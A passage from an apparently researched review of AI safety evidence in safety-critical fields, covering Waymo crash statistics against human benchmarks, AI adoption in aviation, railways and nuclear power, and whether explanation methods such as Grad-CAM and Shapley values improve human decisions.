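The newest comparisons all favour Waymo. Waymo's own comparison covers five times as many miles as the independent one by Teoh and colleagues. Both exclude freeways.

| Source | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Waymo compared with people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, 2021–2024 | Worth reporting to police | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
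| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, 2021–2024 | With injury | 81% lower | 68% to 89% lower |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | With any reported injury | 82% lower | About 79% to 85% lower |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | With serious injury or death | 95% lower | About 85% to 99% lower |

The intervals for Waymo's own figures are approximate and are based on about 182 injury crashes, compared with 1,023 expected from the human benchmark, and about three serious ones, compared with 58 expected. They account for chance but not for any error caused by a badly chosen benchmark.

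The choice of human benchmark matters most in San Francisco. In Phoenix, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.33 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo puts it at 1.95. Waymo adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, and this adjustment explains the whole difference (1.33 / 0.68 = 1.96). In San Francisco, the same adjustment raises Teoh and colleagues' rate from 1.27 to only 1.87, compared with Waymo's benchmark of 6.71.

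Most of the remaining gap probably comes from location. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and crowded districts usually have more crashes. Waymo's method is probably the closer match, but its claim of 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco depends heavily on this weighting. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 64% lower than the adjusted rate of 1.87.

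The advantage varies with the type of crash. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle at 9% of the human rate (95% confidence interval 2% to 37%), based on only two crashes. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo cars at 60% of the rate for human-driven cars (35% to 103%), so there may be no difference. Side-on and angled collisions were 61% less frequent. There were only three cyclist crashes, too few to show whether Waymo was better or worse than human drivers.

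Waymo's larger dataset is more informative about people outside cars. It includes nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with the 65 expected from the benchmark, and seven with pedestrians, compared with 93. Rear-end collisions showed the smallest clear improvement, with 88 injury crashes compared with an expected 169, and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Jang avoided the mileage problem by comparing the mix of crash types across all operators with the mix for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across another vehicle's path both made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. The pattern was similar without the largest operator, but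 the data were too sparse to be sure. The mix of crashes can't show whether any of these companies' cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

An earlier study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which Jang discusses, compared the odds of an accident in matched conditions and found automated vehicles almost twice as likely as human-driven ones to have an accident while turning. The study combined driver assistance with driverless systems, so its result is hard to interpret for either technology on its own. Jang doesn't try to reconcile it with the later result.

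Driverless cars also carry fewer people who could be injured. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues compared with human crashes. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82% less frequent. This is good evidence that empty cars explain only part of the improvement.

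*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, using insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for the latest generation of those cars, so newer safety equipment does not explain much of the difference.

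None of these studies can show whether driverless cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in 50 million Waymo miles. By the rule of three, the true fatal crash rate could still be as high as six per 100 million miles, compared with about 2.2 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately.

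### Criticism and incidents outside the statistics

Critics have questioned both the data and the standard. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* responds to a Bloomberg article in which the researcher Henry Liu said he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" of the subject. The IIHS study largely answers Liu, since its researchers chose their own method and human benchmark, though they still had to use Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

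Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) accepts the result but argues that the average driver is too low a standard, because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than human drivers have does not by itself make a service safe. They defend the comparison as a measure of how people actually drive, which is the right benchmark for deciding whether replacing human drivers would reduce crashes. The comparison doesn't show whether a driverless car could have avoided a particular crash.

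A crash database also misses dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) covers Waymo's December 2025 software recall over how its cars behaved around school buses, and a case in which a Waymo car blocked an ambulance. Delaying an ambulance could cause a death without adding to the crash count. The NTSB is investigating a Waymo car that hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

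### How far a good record carries

Waymo's record is strong evidence that a system with learned components can drive more safely than the average person in real traffic, over hundreds of millions of miles. But the record reflects the whole service, including its sensors, remote staff and choice of streets. It also combines many software releases, so it doesn't show how safe the newest one is.

Another company's cars may fail in different ways. Teoh and colleagues judged that Cruise's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in nine of its 41 driverless crashes worth reporting, compared with 10 of 64 for Waymo. The numbers are small, the two fleets drove on different streets, and Cruise's mileage is missing, so the data can't show whether Cruise was worse than Waymo or as good.

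Safety in a new city is similarly uncertain. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found only two Waymo crashes in about 555,000 miles, a rate 3% higher than that of human drivers. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles there and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark, but nobody could have confirmed that result before the cars had driven those miles. None of the cities in Waymo's data gets much snow, so the data offer little guidance on how safely its cars would drive in a Minneapolis winter.

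Other industries have different hazards and often much stricter targets. At an average of 15 mph, Waymo's 271 million miles would take about 18 million hours, less than 1% of the 3 billion failure-free hours needed to support the aviation target. Waymo cars had about three crashes with serious injuries in that time, including any that other drivers caused. That rate is excellent for city traffic but would be far too high for an airliner's flight controls.

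## Aviation, railways and nuclear power, where AI has little operating history

Aviation, railways and nuclear power have much less experience with machine-learning components than medicine and road transport do. A short list of AI failures in these industries is weak evidence of safety, because software that has never been used outside the laboratory has had no opportunity to cause an accident.

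The good safety records of these industries mostly reflect conventional automation, so they don't make up for AI's short operating history. A reactor protection system, for example, acts when a measurement passes a set limit, as Khalid, Bui and colleagues explain in *Socio-Technical Risk-Informed AI-Driven Automation Trustworthiness Evaluation (ST-RATE)* (2026). Thirty years of correct operation would be evidence that the system's fixed rules are reliable, but not that a neural network would be.

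As with medical devices, some AI failures may go unrecognised. If a maintenance model fails to detect a worn part that later breaks, accident investigators may report only a mechanical fault.

### What is in use in late 2026

Aviation uses AI mostly on the ground. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026) summarises a forum of about 240 aviation professionals, held in Brussels that summer. Their organisations already use AI to process safety reports, analyse incidents, monitor operations and train staff. Participants rejected letting AI make safety decisions. The report draws on what speakers and attendees chose to share, so it shows that these uses exist but not how common they are.

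Some AI advice also affects how aircraft fly. According to Fliegerfaust's *AI in commercial aviation*, Alaska Airlines credits a route-planning system with saving more than 1.2 million gallons of fuel in 2023, and another product learns how each aircraft performs and recommends how it should climb. A poor suggestion from either is more likely to waste fuel than to endanger the flight.

Machine-learning components that warn pilots of danger have only begun to approach certification. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the Swiss start-up Daedalean expected approval by early 2025 for a camera system that helps pilots of small aircraft spot other traffic. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named runway-overrun alerts as the likely first approval by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), with traffic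 detection to follow. Even if Daedalean met its date, its product would have been in service for less than two years. If 500 small aircraft had each flown 200 hours a year with it for two full years without a failure, the rule of three implies that it could still fail as often as once in 67,000 hours.

Other cockpit products are at an earlier stage. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that EASA is examining ten AI systems, picked from 50 submissions, including one that helps crews compare their options when something goes wrong. Bas Gouverneur, whose company develops machine-vision tools for aircraft, told interviewer Alex Scerri that the training data must cover every scenario the system has to handle. The company has divided the world into regions and is flying an aircraft and a helicopter across Europe.

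People still run air traffic and railway control rooms. In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (2025), Mussi, Metelli and colleagues describe how air traffic supervisors decide when to split a region of airspace between controllers or merge it again, without integrated software to advise them. Railway staff deal with delays by changing a train's speed, route or platform. Operators are exploring AI that would suggest these changes or make them automatically, but there are still few real-world examples of people and AI learning from each other in this work. The team includes staff from the German and Swiss railways and Portugal's air traffic service, so it is well placed to describe current practice.

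*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by employees of the train manufacturer Alstom, reports that railways use AI only for functions that are not safety-critical. Engineers use neural networks to predict faults in track circuits, which detect trains, and in the machines that move the points. They use other models to check photographs for damaged wheels. No learned component is currently used to stop a train for an obstacle on the line.

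One reason is the railways' scale of safety integrity levels. The highest, level 4, allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours for each function, and the lowest, level 1, fewer than one in 100,000. On the driverless Copenhagen Metro, the equipment that prevents conflicting routes is at level 4 and the doors are at level 3. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues point out that AI models are typically designed to be 80% to 99% accurate. A model that was 99% accurate and made one safety decision an hour would average one error every 100 hours. To meet even level 1, fewer than one in 1,000 of those errors could be dangerous.

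A model that is "not safety-critical" as railways use it today can become safety-critical if they use it differently. Errors by a wheel inspection model do little harm while staff still check the wheels themselves. If the railway relies on the model to justify fewer manual checks, a missed crack could derail a train.

The nuclear power applications that Khalid and colleagues describe are mainly research and demonstrations, such as tools that predict equipment failures and language models that help diagnose faults. Operations and maintenance make up about two-thirds of the running costs of existing US plants, so owners have a strong financial reason to automate. Modernisation programmes commonly keep people as the main decision-makers in work that affects safety.

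The nuclear industry also has no agreed way to measure how far it can trust an AI system. Some researchers compare a system's outputs with what happened, but nuclear plants have produced few such outputs, and those may come from conditions unlike the ones in which the system will work. Others rate qualities such as robustness and transparency, but the ratings depend heavily on the rater's judgement. Khalid and colleagues propose calculating how confident an operator can be that the system will work as expected, using a model that combines the software, the staff and the physical events in the plant. They test the method on software that monitors for fires, a job plants otherwise give to a person.

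### What 175 aviation studies cover

Research on AI in aviation is much broader than its use in practice. Yiu and colleagues review 175 studies, of which 93 concern flight operations, 25 concern air traffic, three concern both, and 54 concern accidents. Of the 121 studies that are not about accidents, 59 assess human performance and 62 design safety systems.

The most common topics are accident analysis (31 studies), pilots' and controllers' mental workload (23) and landing (21). Only four studies concern teamwork between pilots and AI, including virtual copilots, and one concerns an emergency system. The reviewers excluded maintenance, so their review does not cover the kind of AI that railways adopted first.

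Researchers often report high accuracy on stored data, but a cockpit system must work with live data. It has to combine measurements that arrive at different rates and finish its calculations while the answer is still useful. For example, before a model can estimate a pilot's workload from brain signals, software must cut the recording into short segments, remove electrical noise and often convert the signal into frequencies. Some research teams also rely on an expert to check the cleaned signal, so their systems can't run unattended in flight.

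A model that scores well on short segments can also make many errors. Lam and Chan (2024), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, describe a model that detected workload with 94% accuracy from two seconds of brain signals. An hour contains 1,800 such segments, and at that accuracy the model would misjudge about 108 of them. Averaging over a longer period could remove many of these errors but would delay the result.

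Aviation studies often rely on narrow data. Yiu and colleagues found that many researchers used flight simulators and that studies of human performance usually had only 10 to 30 participants, because qualified pilots are hard to recruit. Most accident researchers used reports from the US National Transportation Safety Board, which are detailed and easy to obtain but may not represent accidents elsewhere. Airlines often keep their flight recordings confidential, so other researchers can't repeat the studies that use them.

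Yiu and colleagues' most important criticism is that researchers build models without studying how pilots and controllers would use the output. A paper might show that software can recognise an overloaded pilot but not what should happen next. The reviewers inferred this problem from what the papers left out, and they don't say how many papers had it. The papers' plans for future work support the criticism. Forty papers called for more data, 35 for better algorithms and 23 for real-world data to test the models, but the reviewers' list of common requests does not include research on how operators respond.

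Yiu and colleagues also used two AI models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, to identify the main challenges in the field, and neither model's output included how people and AI interact. The reviewers attribute this omission to the models' limited reasoning, but they gave the models only titles, abstracts and dates, while the reviewers had read the full papers.

Lam and Chan reached a similar conclusion from 32 studies of AI for piloted aircraft, most of which proposed concepts without testing them. Their selection is hard to follow, since the exclusions they list would leave 45 papers rather than 32.

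### From a test score to a cockpit warning

Hard-landing prediction still needs much work, despite a promising test. A hard landing is a touchdown whose force exceeds the aircraft's limit, which can damage the aircraft and injure passengers. Computer Vision Center's *E-PILOTS* (2021) describes a machine-learning system that predicts hard landings during the approach with 78% accuracy. The project's developers called this very promising because few systems could predict hard landings at all.

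The prediction has to come early enough to act on. Mussi and colleagues describe a concept from power grids called the last time to decide, which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. A pilot can avoid a bad landing by abandoning the approach and climbing away (a go-around), but the engines and the aircraft need time to respond, so a warning just before touchdown comes too late.

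Some of the best evidence about a safety event becomes available too late for a warning. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Flight Safety Events?* (2026), a language model explains one hard landing partly by the 2.25 seconds the aircraft took to descend the last 20 feet. That figure is known only at touchdown, so it is useful for discussing the landing with the crew afterwards, which is the purpose of such explanations, but not for warning them. A fair test of a warning system has to exclude data from after the last moment when a decision could be made.

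The aircraft must also supply the data during the approach. Most of the landing studies that Yiu and colleagues reviewed used data from quick access recorders, which store flight measurements for airlines to analyse later. The reviewers note that feeding this data to a model in real time is difficult. If a measurement arrives late or not at all, the accuracy measured on complete recordings no longer applies.

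False alarms are a bigger obstacle. Suppose that one approach in 100 would end in a hard landing, and that the 78% accuracy applies equally to hard and normal landings. In 10,000 approaches, the system would warn of 78 hard landings and miss 22. It would give false warnings on 2,178 of the 9,900 normal approaches, or about 28 for every correct warning. If pilots went around after every warning, they would abandon more than a fifth of all approaches. For half the warnings to be correct, the system would have to give no warning on 99.2% of normal approaches while still catching 78% of the hard landings.

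Even with a correct prediction of a hard landing, the pilot still has to decide what to do. The remedy might be a small correction or a go-around, which uses more fuel and puts the aircraft back into busy airspace. Yiu and colleagues find that studies of hard landings leave this question open. The E-PILOTS project addressed how to present information by developing a second learned system, which monitors the pilot's mental state and controls when extra details appear. That system can also make mistakes, such as holding back a detail the pilot needs.

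Participants at the Flight Safety Foundation forum warned that a model that works at one airport may not work at another with different terrain or procedures. An airline would therefore need to test the system locally, at first without showing its warnings to pilots. It could then run a simulator trial to find out whether crews with the warning make fewer hard landings and how many good approaches they abandon, since accuracy on recorded flights measures neither.

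### What AI might do about human error

The case for using AI in these industries is strong, because people make mistakes too. Gursel and colleagues cite estimates that human error is responsible for 75% of aviation accidents and contributes to a similar or larger share of shipping accidents. The reviewers acknowledge that these figures vary with the definition of error. The estimates also leave out the accidents that people prevented, so they don't show how many accidents would remain if software took over.

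Of the 58 studies in the review, 14 use AI to describe past errors, 24 to predict errors or accidents, and 13 to recommend or take actions. The other seven use generative models, for example to summarise incident reports. Analysing past accidents can improve safety without putting AI in control. After one maritime study, for instance, researchers recommended better training and communication on ships.

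Only 14 of the 58 studies aim to catch a problem while someone can still correct it, and eight of those concern nuclear plants. In one project, software follows an operator's actions during a simulated emergency, such as a loss of reactor coolant, and warns them if they depart from the written procedure. In another, software predicts how temperatures, pressures and other plant measurements will change after an operator's action, so the operator can compare the forecast with what they intended. These are sensible uses of AI because an operator under pressure can easily skip a step, and the software provides a second check.

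The nuclear studies also have a serious shortage of data, because real plants have had too few accidents to provide enough training examples. Researchers generate examples in simulators instead, but simulating the flow of heat and water in a reactor takes so much computing that the simulations can't cover every way an accident might develop. A warning system trained on simulated coolant losses might therefore not be tested on a real one until an emergency.

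Results from one industry don't always carry over to another. Gursel and colleagues describe a medical study in which ChatGPT detected 95% of diagnostic errors, and an aviation study in which a similar model fell short of an expert's expectations when classifying pilots' decision errors. Both studies date from 2024, and current models may do better at either task.

Aviation's low accident rate makes the benefits of AI almost as hard to prove as its safety. Yiu and colleagues cite an industry figure of 1.13 accidents per million flights in 2024. They call this part of a rising trend because the 2023 figure was 1.09, but two years can't establish a trend. At the 2024 rate, an airline with 500,000 flights a year would average about one accident every two years. If AI halved that rate, the airline would need decades of records to distinguish the improvement from luck. Researchers can measure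 more frequent events instead, such as skipped steps in a simulator, but they have to show that fewer skipped steps lead to fewer accidents.

### Infrastructure and the people who work with AI

Accident rates also leave out harm to workers. Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) examine harms more broadly in *The AI Safety Paradox*, written for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that supports engineering safety. They analysed 333 sources, including news reports and social media posts, in a search limited to 20 days. Because their study was not a systematic review, it is better at identifying possible harms than at showing how common they are.

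The report's main finding is that AI often improves safety in one respect while creating new risks in another. In power, water and transport systems, AI helps engineers find faults and plan maintenance. The report warns that general-purpose models could introduce new problems, such as invented information or subtle errors in code. The warning is reasonable, but the report's detailed infrastructure examples are self-driving cars and financial services, so it offers little direct evidence about aircraft, trains or reactors.

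Robots can prevent injuries by taking over dangerous lifting and repetitive work. But Coldicutt and colleagues also cite research linking the spread of robots to depression and anxiety among workers in China, and to more deaths from drugs and alcohol in the United States. In Germany, new jobs and retraining seem to have softened the effect for some workers. These studies concern robots in general, many of which follow fixed programs, so the harm may come from insecure jobs rather than anything particular to learned software.

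Robots that are safe behind a factory fence may not be safe on building sites, where they work close to people and the layout keeps changing. Coldicutt and colleagues cite evidence that robots can't always cope with these changes, which creates new physical risks and means that workers need extra training.

Other workers help build self-driving cars they never see, by marking vehicles, pedestrians and lane edges in the images used to train them. Some of these labellers in Kenya earn as little as $5.42 for a day of up to 12 hours, without a formal contract. Such conditions harm the workers and reward speed over care. A manufacturer that buys a finished model often can't find out who labelled the training data, so it can't easily check the labels against a written standard like the one SMIRK's developers set for their pedestrian images.

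## Opacity, and what explanation methods add

Opacity remains a problem even for a manufacturer that labelled its own training data. Researchers have developed many methods for explaining the outputs of neural networks and other opaque models. The usefulness of an explanation depends on who needs it and what that person has to do next.

### What engineers, operators and investigators need

Engineers can use explanations to find faults before a system goes into service. One common fault is a shortcut, in which a model relies on something that merely tends to accompany the right answer in its training data. *Mask of Truth* warns that medical image models can rely on irrelevant parts of an image, which inflates their test scores and leads to poor results on data from elsewhere. Engineers can study hundreds of explanations over several weeks and test anything odd with an experiment, so an occasional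 misleading explanation does little harm.

An operator must accept or reject a single output, sometimes within seconds. Clinicians interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* thought the need for an explanation depended on the decision. One nurse saw less need for an explanation when software assigns a patient to a bed than when it diagnoses pneumonia, which doctors can confuse with other lung diseases. Another thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff.

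To reconstruct an accident, an investigator needs the original inputs, the exact version of the software, and a timed record of what the system detected and did. After the Uber accident in Tempe, investigators could trace the car's changing classifications because its software produced them as a separate step. A car that uses one network to turn camera images directly into driving decisions may have no such step to record. The systematic review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) notes that engineers can trace errors more easily in a system built from separate modules.

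One explanation seldom serves all these people. A picture showing that a detector responded mainly to the bicycle might have helped Uber's engineers find a gap in their training data. The operator in the car would have had no time to study it, and investigators couldn't have learned from it why the software left hard braking to the operator.

### Models that people can read

Kuznietsov and colleagues call a system interpretable if it is simple enough for a reasonably experienced user to follow how it gets from input to output. A short decision tree and a formula that adds up weighted measurements both meet this definition. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished model, and it can misdescribe the model even when the model's answer is right.

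Interpretable models can handle some parts of driving. In one study in the review, a traffic sign classifier extracts features such as colour and shape, then learns logical rules about them. It withstood adversarial attacks better than the systems it was compared with. Some planning programs search a small tree of possible manoeuvres, such as changing lane, and an engineer can read the tree to see which alternatives the program rejected.

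These designs have drawbacks. Experts must choose the features or manoeuvres, and any mistakes they make become part of the model. A decision tree with thousands of branches may be as hard to follow as a neural network. Wiggerthale and Reich (2024), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Critical Decision Systems*, say that more explainable models are usually simpler and therefore less accurate. Kuznietsov and colleagues note, however, that some researchers doubt this trade-off exists.

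One compromise is to make a network first identify concepts that people recognise and then give its final answer. An engineer can check whether it found the right concepts in an image of a pedestrian, but still cannot see how it recognised each one.

### How heat maps work

A heat map colours the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's answer. The most popular method, Grad-CAM, uses small grids from a late layer of the network. Each grid Aₖ shows where the network found a particular pattern. The method calculates how much strengthening that pattern would raise the score for the chosen category, such as tooth decay, and uses the average as a weight αₖ. It then combines the grids:

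heat map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + α_K A_K)

Setting negative values to zero leaves only the areas that support the answer. Software then stretches the result to fit the image and lays it on top.

The map shows a location but not what the network detected there. A bright patch on a tooth could mean that the network detected decay or that it responded to the edge of a filling. The grid is also much coarser than the original image, so the patch may cover several structures.

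A more serious problem is that a heat map can look right and still be wrong about the model. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it makes sense to a person, and faithful if it matches what drives the model's output. A radiologist can judge plausibility by looking at the map, but testing faithfulness requires an experiment. Researchers can cover the highlighted area and check whether the model's score falls further than when they cover an equally large area elsewhere. They can also replace the network's learned numbers with random ones. If the map barely changes, it can't be showing what the network learned.

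### How Shapley values divide the credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In machine learning, the players are the model's inputs, called features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction and a baseline. The credit for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, v(S) is the prediction when the model has only the features in the set S, and |S| is the number of features in that set. The sum covers every set that leaves out feature i. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when i joins the set, and the first is a weight. Together they give the average change that the feature makes over every possible order of adding the features.

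Suppose that a model predicts a patient's risk as 0.10 with neither of two features, 0.40 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone, and 0.80 with both. If A comes first, it adds 0.30 and B then adds 0.40. If B comes first, it adds 0.10 and A then adds 0.60. The credits are

A: (0.30 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.45

B: (0.40 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.25

They sum to 0.70, the whole difference between 0.10 and 0.80.

The first model's four predictions describe it completely, but the two credits don't show how the features work together. A second model might predict 0.55 with A alone and 0.35 with B alone, with the other two predictions unchanged. Its credits would be the same, but the effects of A and B would simply add up. In the first model, removing B from a patient who has both features lowers the prediction by 0.40, although B's credit is only 0.25.

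The calculation also uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it can't show the steps inside the model. A decision tree and a neural network that always gave the same predictions would get the same Shapley values.

The values also don't identify causes. In Epic's first sepsis model, an antibiotic order that raised a patient's score would get a positive value, but withholding the antibiotics would lower the score but not the risk of sepsis, and might kill the patient. An engineer could still use the value to spot that the model depends on such orders.

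Most models can't run with a feature missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other cases, and the choice of cases affects the credits. The number of sets also doubles with each added feature. Twenty features produce more than a million sets, so programs often estimate the credits from a sample of sets. SHAP is the best-known method for doing this. Another popular method, LIME, makes many small changes to one input, records how the model responds, and fits a simple model to the responses. The simple model may be a poor guide to inputs that differ more from the original.

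### What reviews of explanation methods found

Post-hoc methods dominate the research on explaining AI in safety-critical systems. Wiggerthale and Reich searched two computing libraries for work on the subject and kept 84 of 508 publications. SHAP appeared in 32, LIME in 18, and Grad-CAM and related heat maps in eight. Most of the papers proposed a new framework or method, and only 15 were empirical studies. Researchers don't agree on which method works best. One paper found SHAP more stable than LIME, while another found LIME and Grad-CAM more reliable.

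Kuznietsov and colleagues also reviewed 84 papers, which they found through a separate search on automated driving. They conclude that explanations based on Shapley values or heat maps are inconsistent and may be incorrect, and that researchers usually evaluate them only superficially. Most work on perception explains how a system interprets camera images. The reviewers found much less on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, or on the software that controls the vehicle's movement. They recommend combining several explanation and monitoring methods so that one can catch what another misses, but the framework they propose for this is still conceptual.

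In medicine, the best recent counts of how explanation methods are used and checked come from dentistry. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies on tasks such as finding tooth decay and estimating age from X-rays. Grad-CAM accounted for 36 of the 76 uses of an explanation method. In 56 studies, researchers checked whether the explanation pointed to a sensible part of the anatomy, but mostly by eye. Only six studies formally compared the highlighted areas with a reference, such as an outline of the diseased area.

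None of the 61 studies tested whether the explanations were faithful. This count depends partly on definitions. Two studies evaluated explanations by ablation (removing something and measuring the effect), but the reviewers evidently did not accept that as a test of faithfulness. Even counting those two, dentists have almost no evidence that the highlighted areas drove the models' answers.

Only two of the dental studies included external validation. This matters for the explanations as well as for accuracy, because a model could remain accurate at a new clinic while relying on different features. The reviewers judged 48 of the studies at high risk of bias. In sixteen studies, dentists or other readers assessed cases or outputs in a structured way. Three studies evaluated usability, and one measured trust.

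Tests with people appear to be even rarer across explainable AI as a whole. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on the subject and confirmed that 128 of them (0.7%) had tested an explanation method with people. The true share is almost certainly higher, because they read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation". They would have missed a paper that described its test as, say, a trial with six radiologists. An earlier survey they cite found user tests in one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences, which is closer to the dental figure of 16 in 61.

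Many of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers did not say how many people took part, and others used students instead of the pilots or doctors who would use the system. Some researchers only asked participants whether they found the output explainable, but a person can honestly say yes and still make a mistake by following the explanation.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

In a fair test of explanations, everyone sees the same AI predictions, but only some people also see the explanations. Without that comparison, researchers can mistake the benefit of the predictions for a benefit of the explanations.

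In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled 33 such studies and others that compared explained AI advice with no advice. People who received predictions with explanations outperformed people without AI help by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people who received predictions alone by only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points among participants, explanations would add less than one percentage point.

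Even this small gain may be an overestimate. It was 0.28 in studies at high risk of bias but only 0.05, which chance could explain, in those at low risk. Haag found no clear difference between types of explanation. The analysis covers only tasks with right and wrong answers, and a few studies found unusually large effects in either direction that are not visible in the average.

A study of 35 neurosurgeons fits this pattern. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated eight studies, about 16% of the total, at low risk of bias, including this one. The surgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% when they also had heat maps. The last increase was not statistically significant.

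The strongest favourable result comes from a Siemens factory. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, randomly assigned workers to inspect electronic products with an AI quality score alone or with the score and a heat map. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy rates for faulty and faultless products, was 88.6% with the score alone and 96.3% with the heat map. Workers with the heat map took no longer to decide. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions, and heat maps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%.

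The two groups improved in different ways. The table compares them with participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which tested explanations written in ordinary language.

| Experiment | Followed correct AI output, without and with explanation | Overruled wrong AI output, without and with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, Senoner and colleagues | 93.5%, 98.6% | 86.4%, 96.9% |
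| Radiologists, Senoner and colleagues | 72.4%, 82.1% | 57.7%, 50.8% |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 69.9%, 74.6% | 40.0%, 37.7% |

Only the factory workers became better at catching the AI's mistakes. They had a picture of a faultless product beside the one they were inspecting, so when the heat map highlighted a component, they could compare it with the same component in the faultless product. A radiologist has no picture of the same patient's lungs without the suspected lesion. This difference may explain the results, though the experiments did not test it.

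The radiologists' overall accuracy still rose because the AI was right more often than it was wrong. Suppose an AI system is right on 900 of 1,000 scans. At the rates seen in the experiment, heat maps would lead radiologists to accept about 87 more correct outputs and seven more wrong ones. This is a net benefit if all errors are equally harmful, but perhaps not if the seven are missed cancers and the 87 would have been unnecessary follow-up scans. In the experiment, both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the benefit came from fewer false alarms.

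Other experiments found more agreement with the AI but no gain in accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. Persuasive explanations also made response times longer and less predictable, which could matter in a cockpit or control room. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' accuracy was 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they saw the explanation, but their confidence rose. They would have done much better by always following the AI, which they knew had been right about 76% of the time.

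People also respond differently to the same explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated how far along pregnancies were. The AI's predictions reduced their errors, but explanations did not significantly change their trust or reliance. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful became more confident about some estimates and less confident about others, as they should if they were using the explanations to judge each case. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people tended to rely on the system more if they made more use of its explanations, and less if they used the underlying evidence. This correlation doesn't show that giving people evidence makes them more careful.

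Explanations may work better when people find out whether they were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI against the better of the person or the AI alone. When people received explanations but no feedback, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse. With both explanations and feedback, it did 0.30 better, but the uncertainty interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none randomly assigned it, so other differences between the studies might explain the result.

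If feedback matters most, medicine is especially difficult because missed diagnoses often come to light late or never. Pilots may also lack feedback, since they may never face the emergency a warning system is designed for. Factories can provide it by inserting products with known defects and telling workers the answer immediately. Elsewhere, training on past cases with known outcomes could provide some of the missing feedback.

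### Whether an opaque model is acceptable

Some researchers conclude that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin as a leading advocate of this view. The argument is that if a post-hoc explanation matched the model perfectly, people could use it as the model. If it doesn't match, it will sometimes mislead them, and they can't easily tell when. Users of an interpretable model avoid this problem because they read the actual calculation, and they can also find a dangerous rule that no test triggered.

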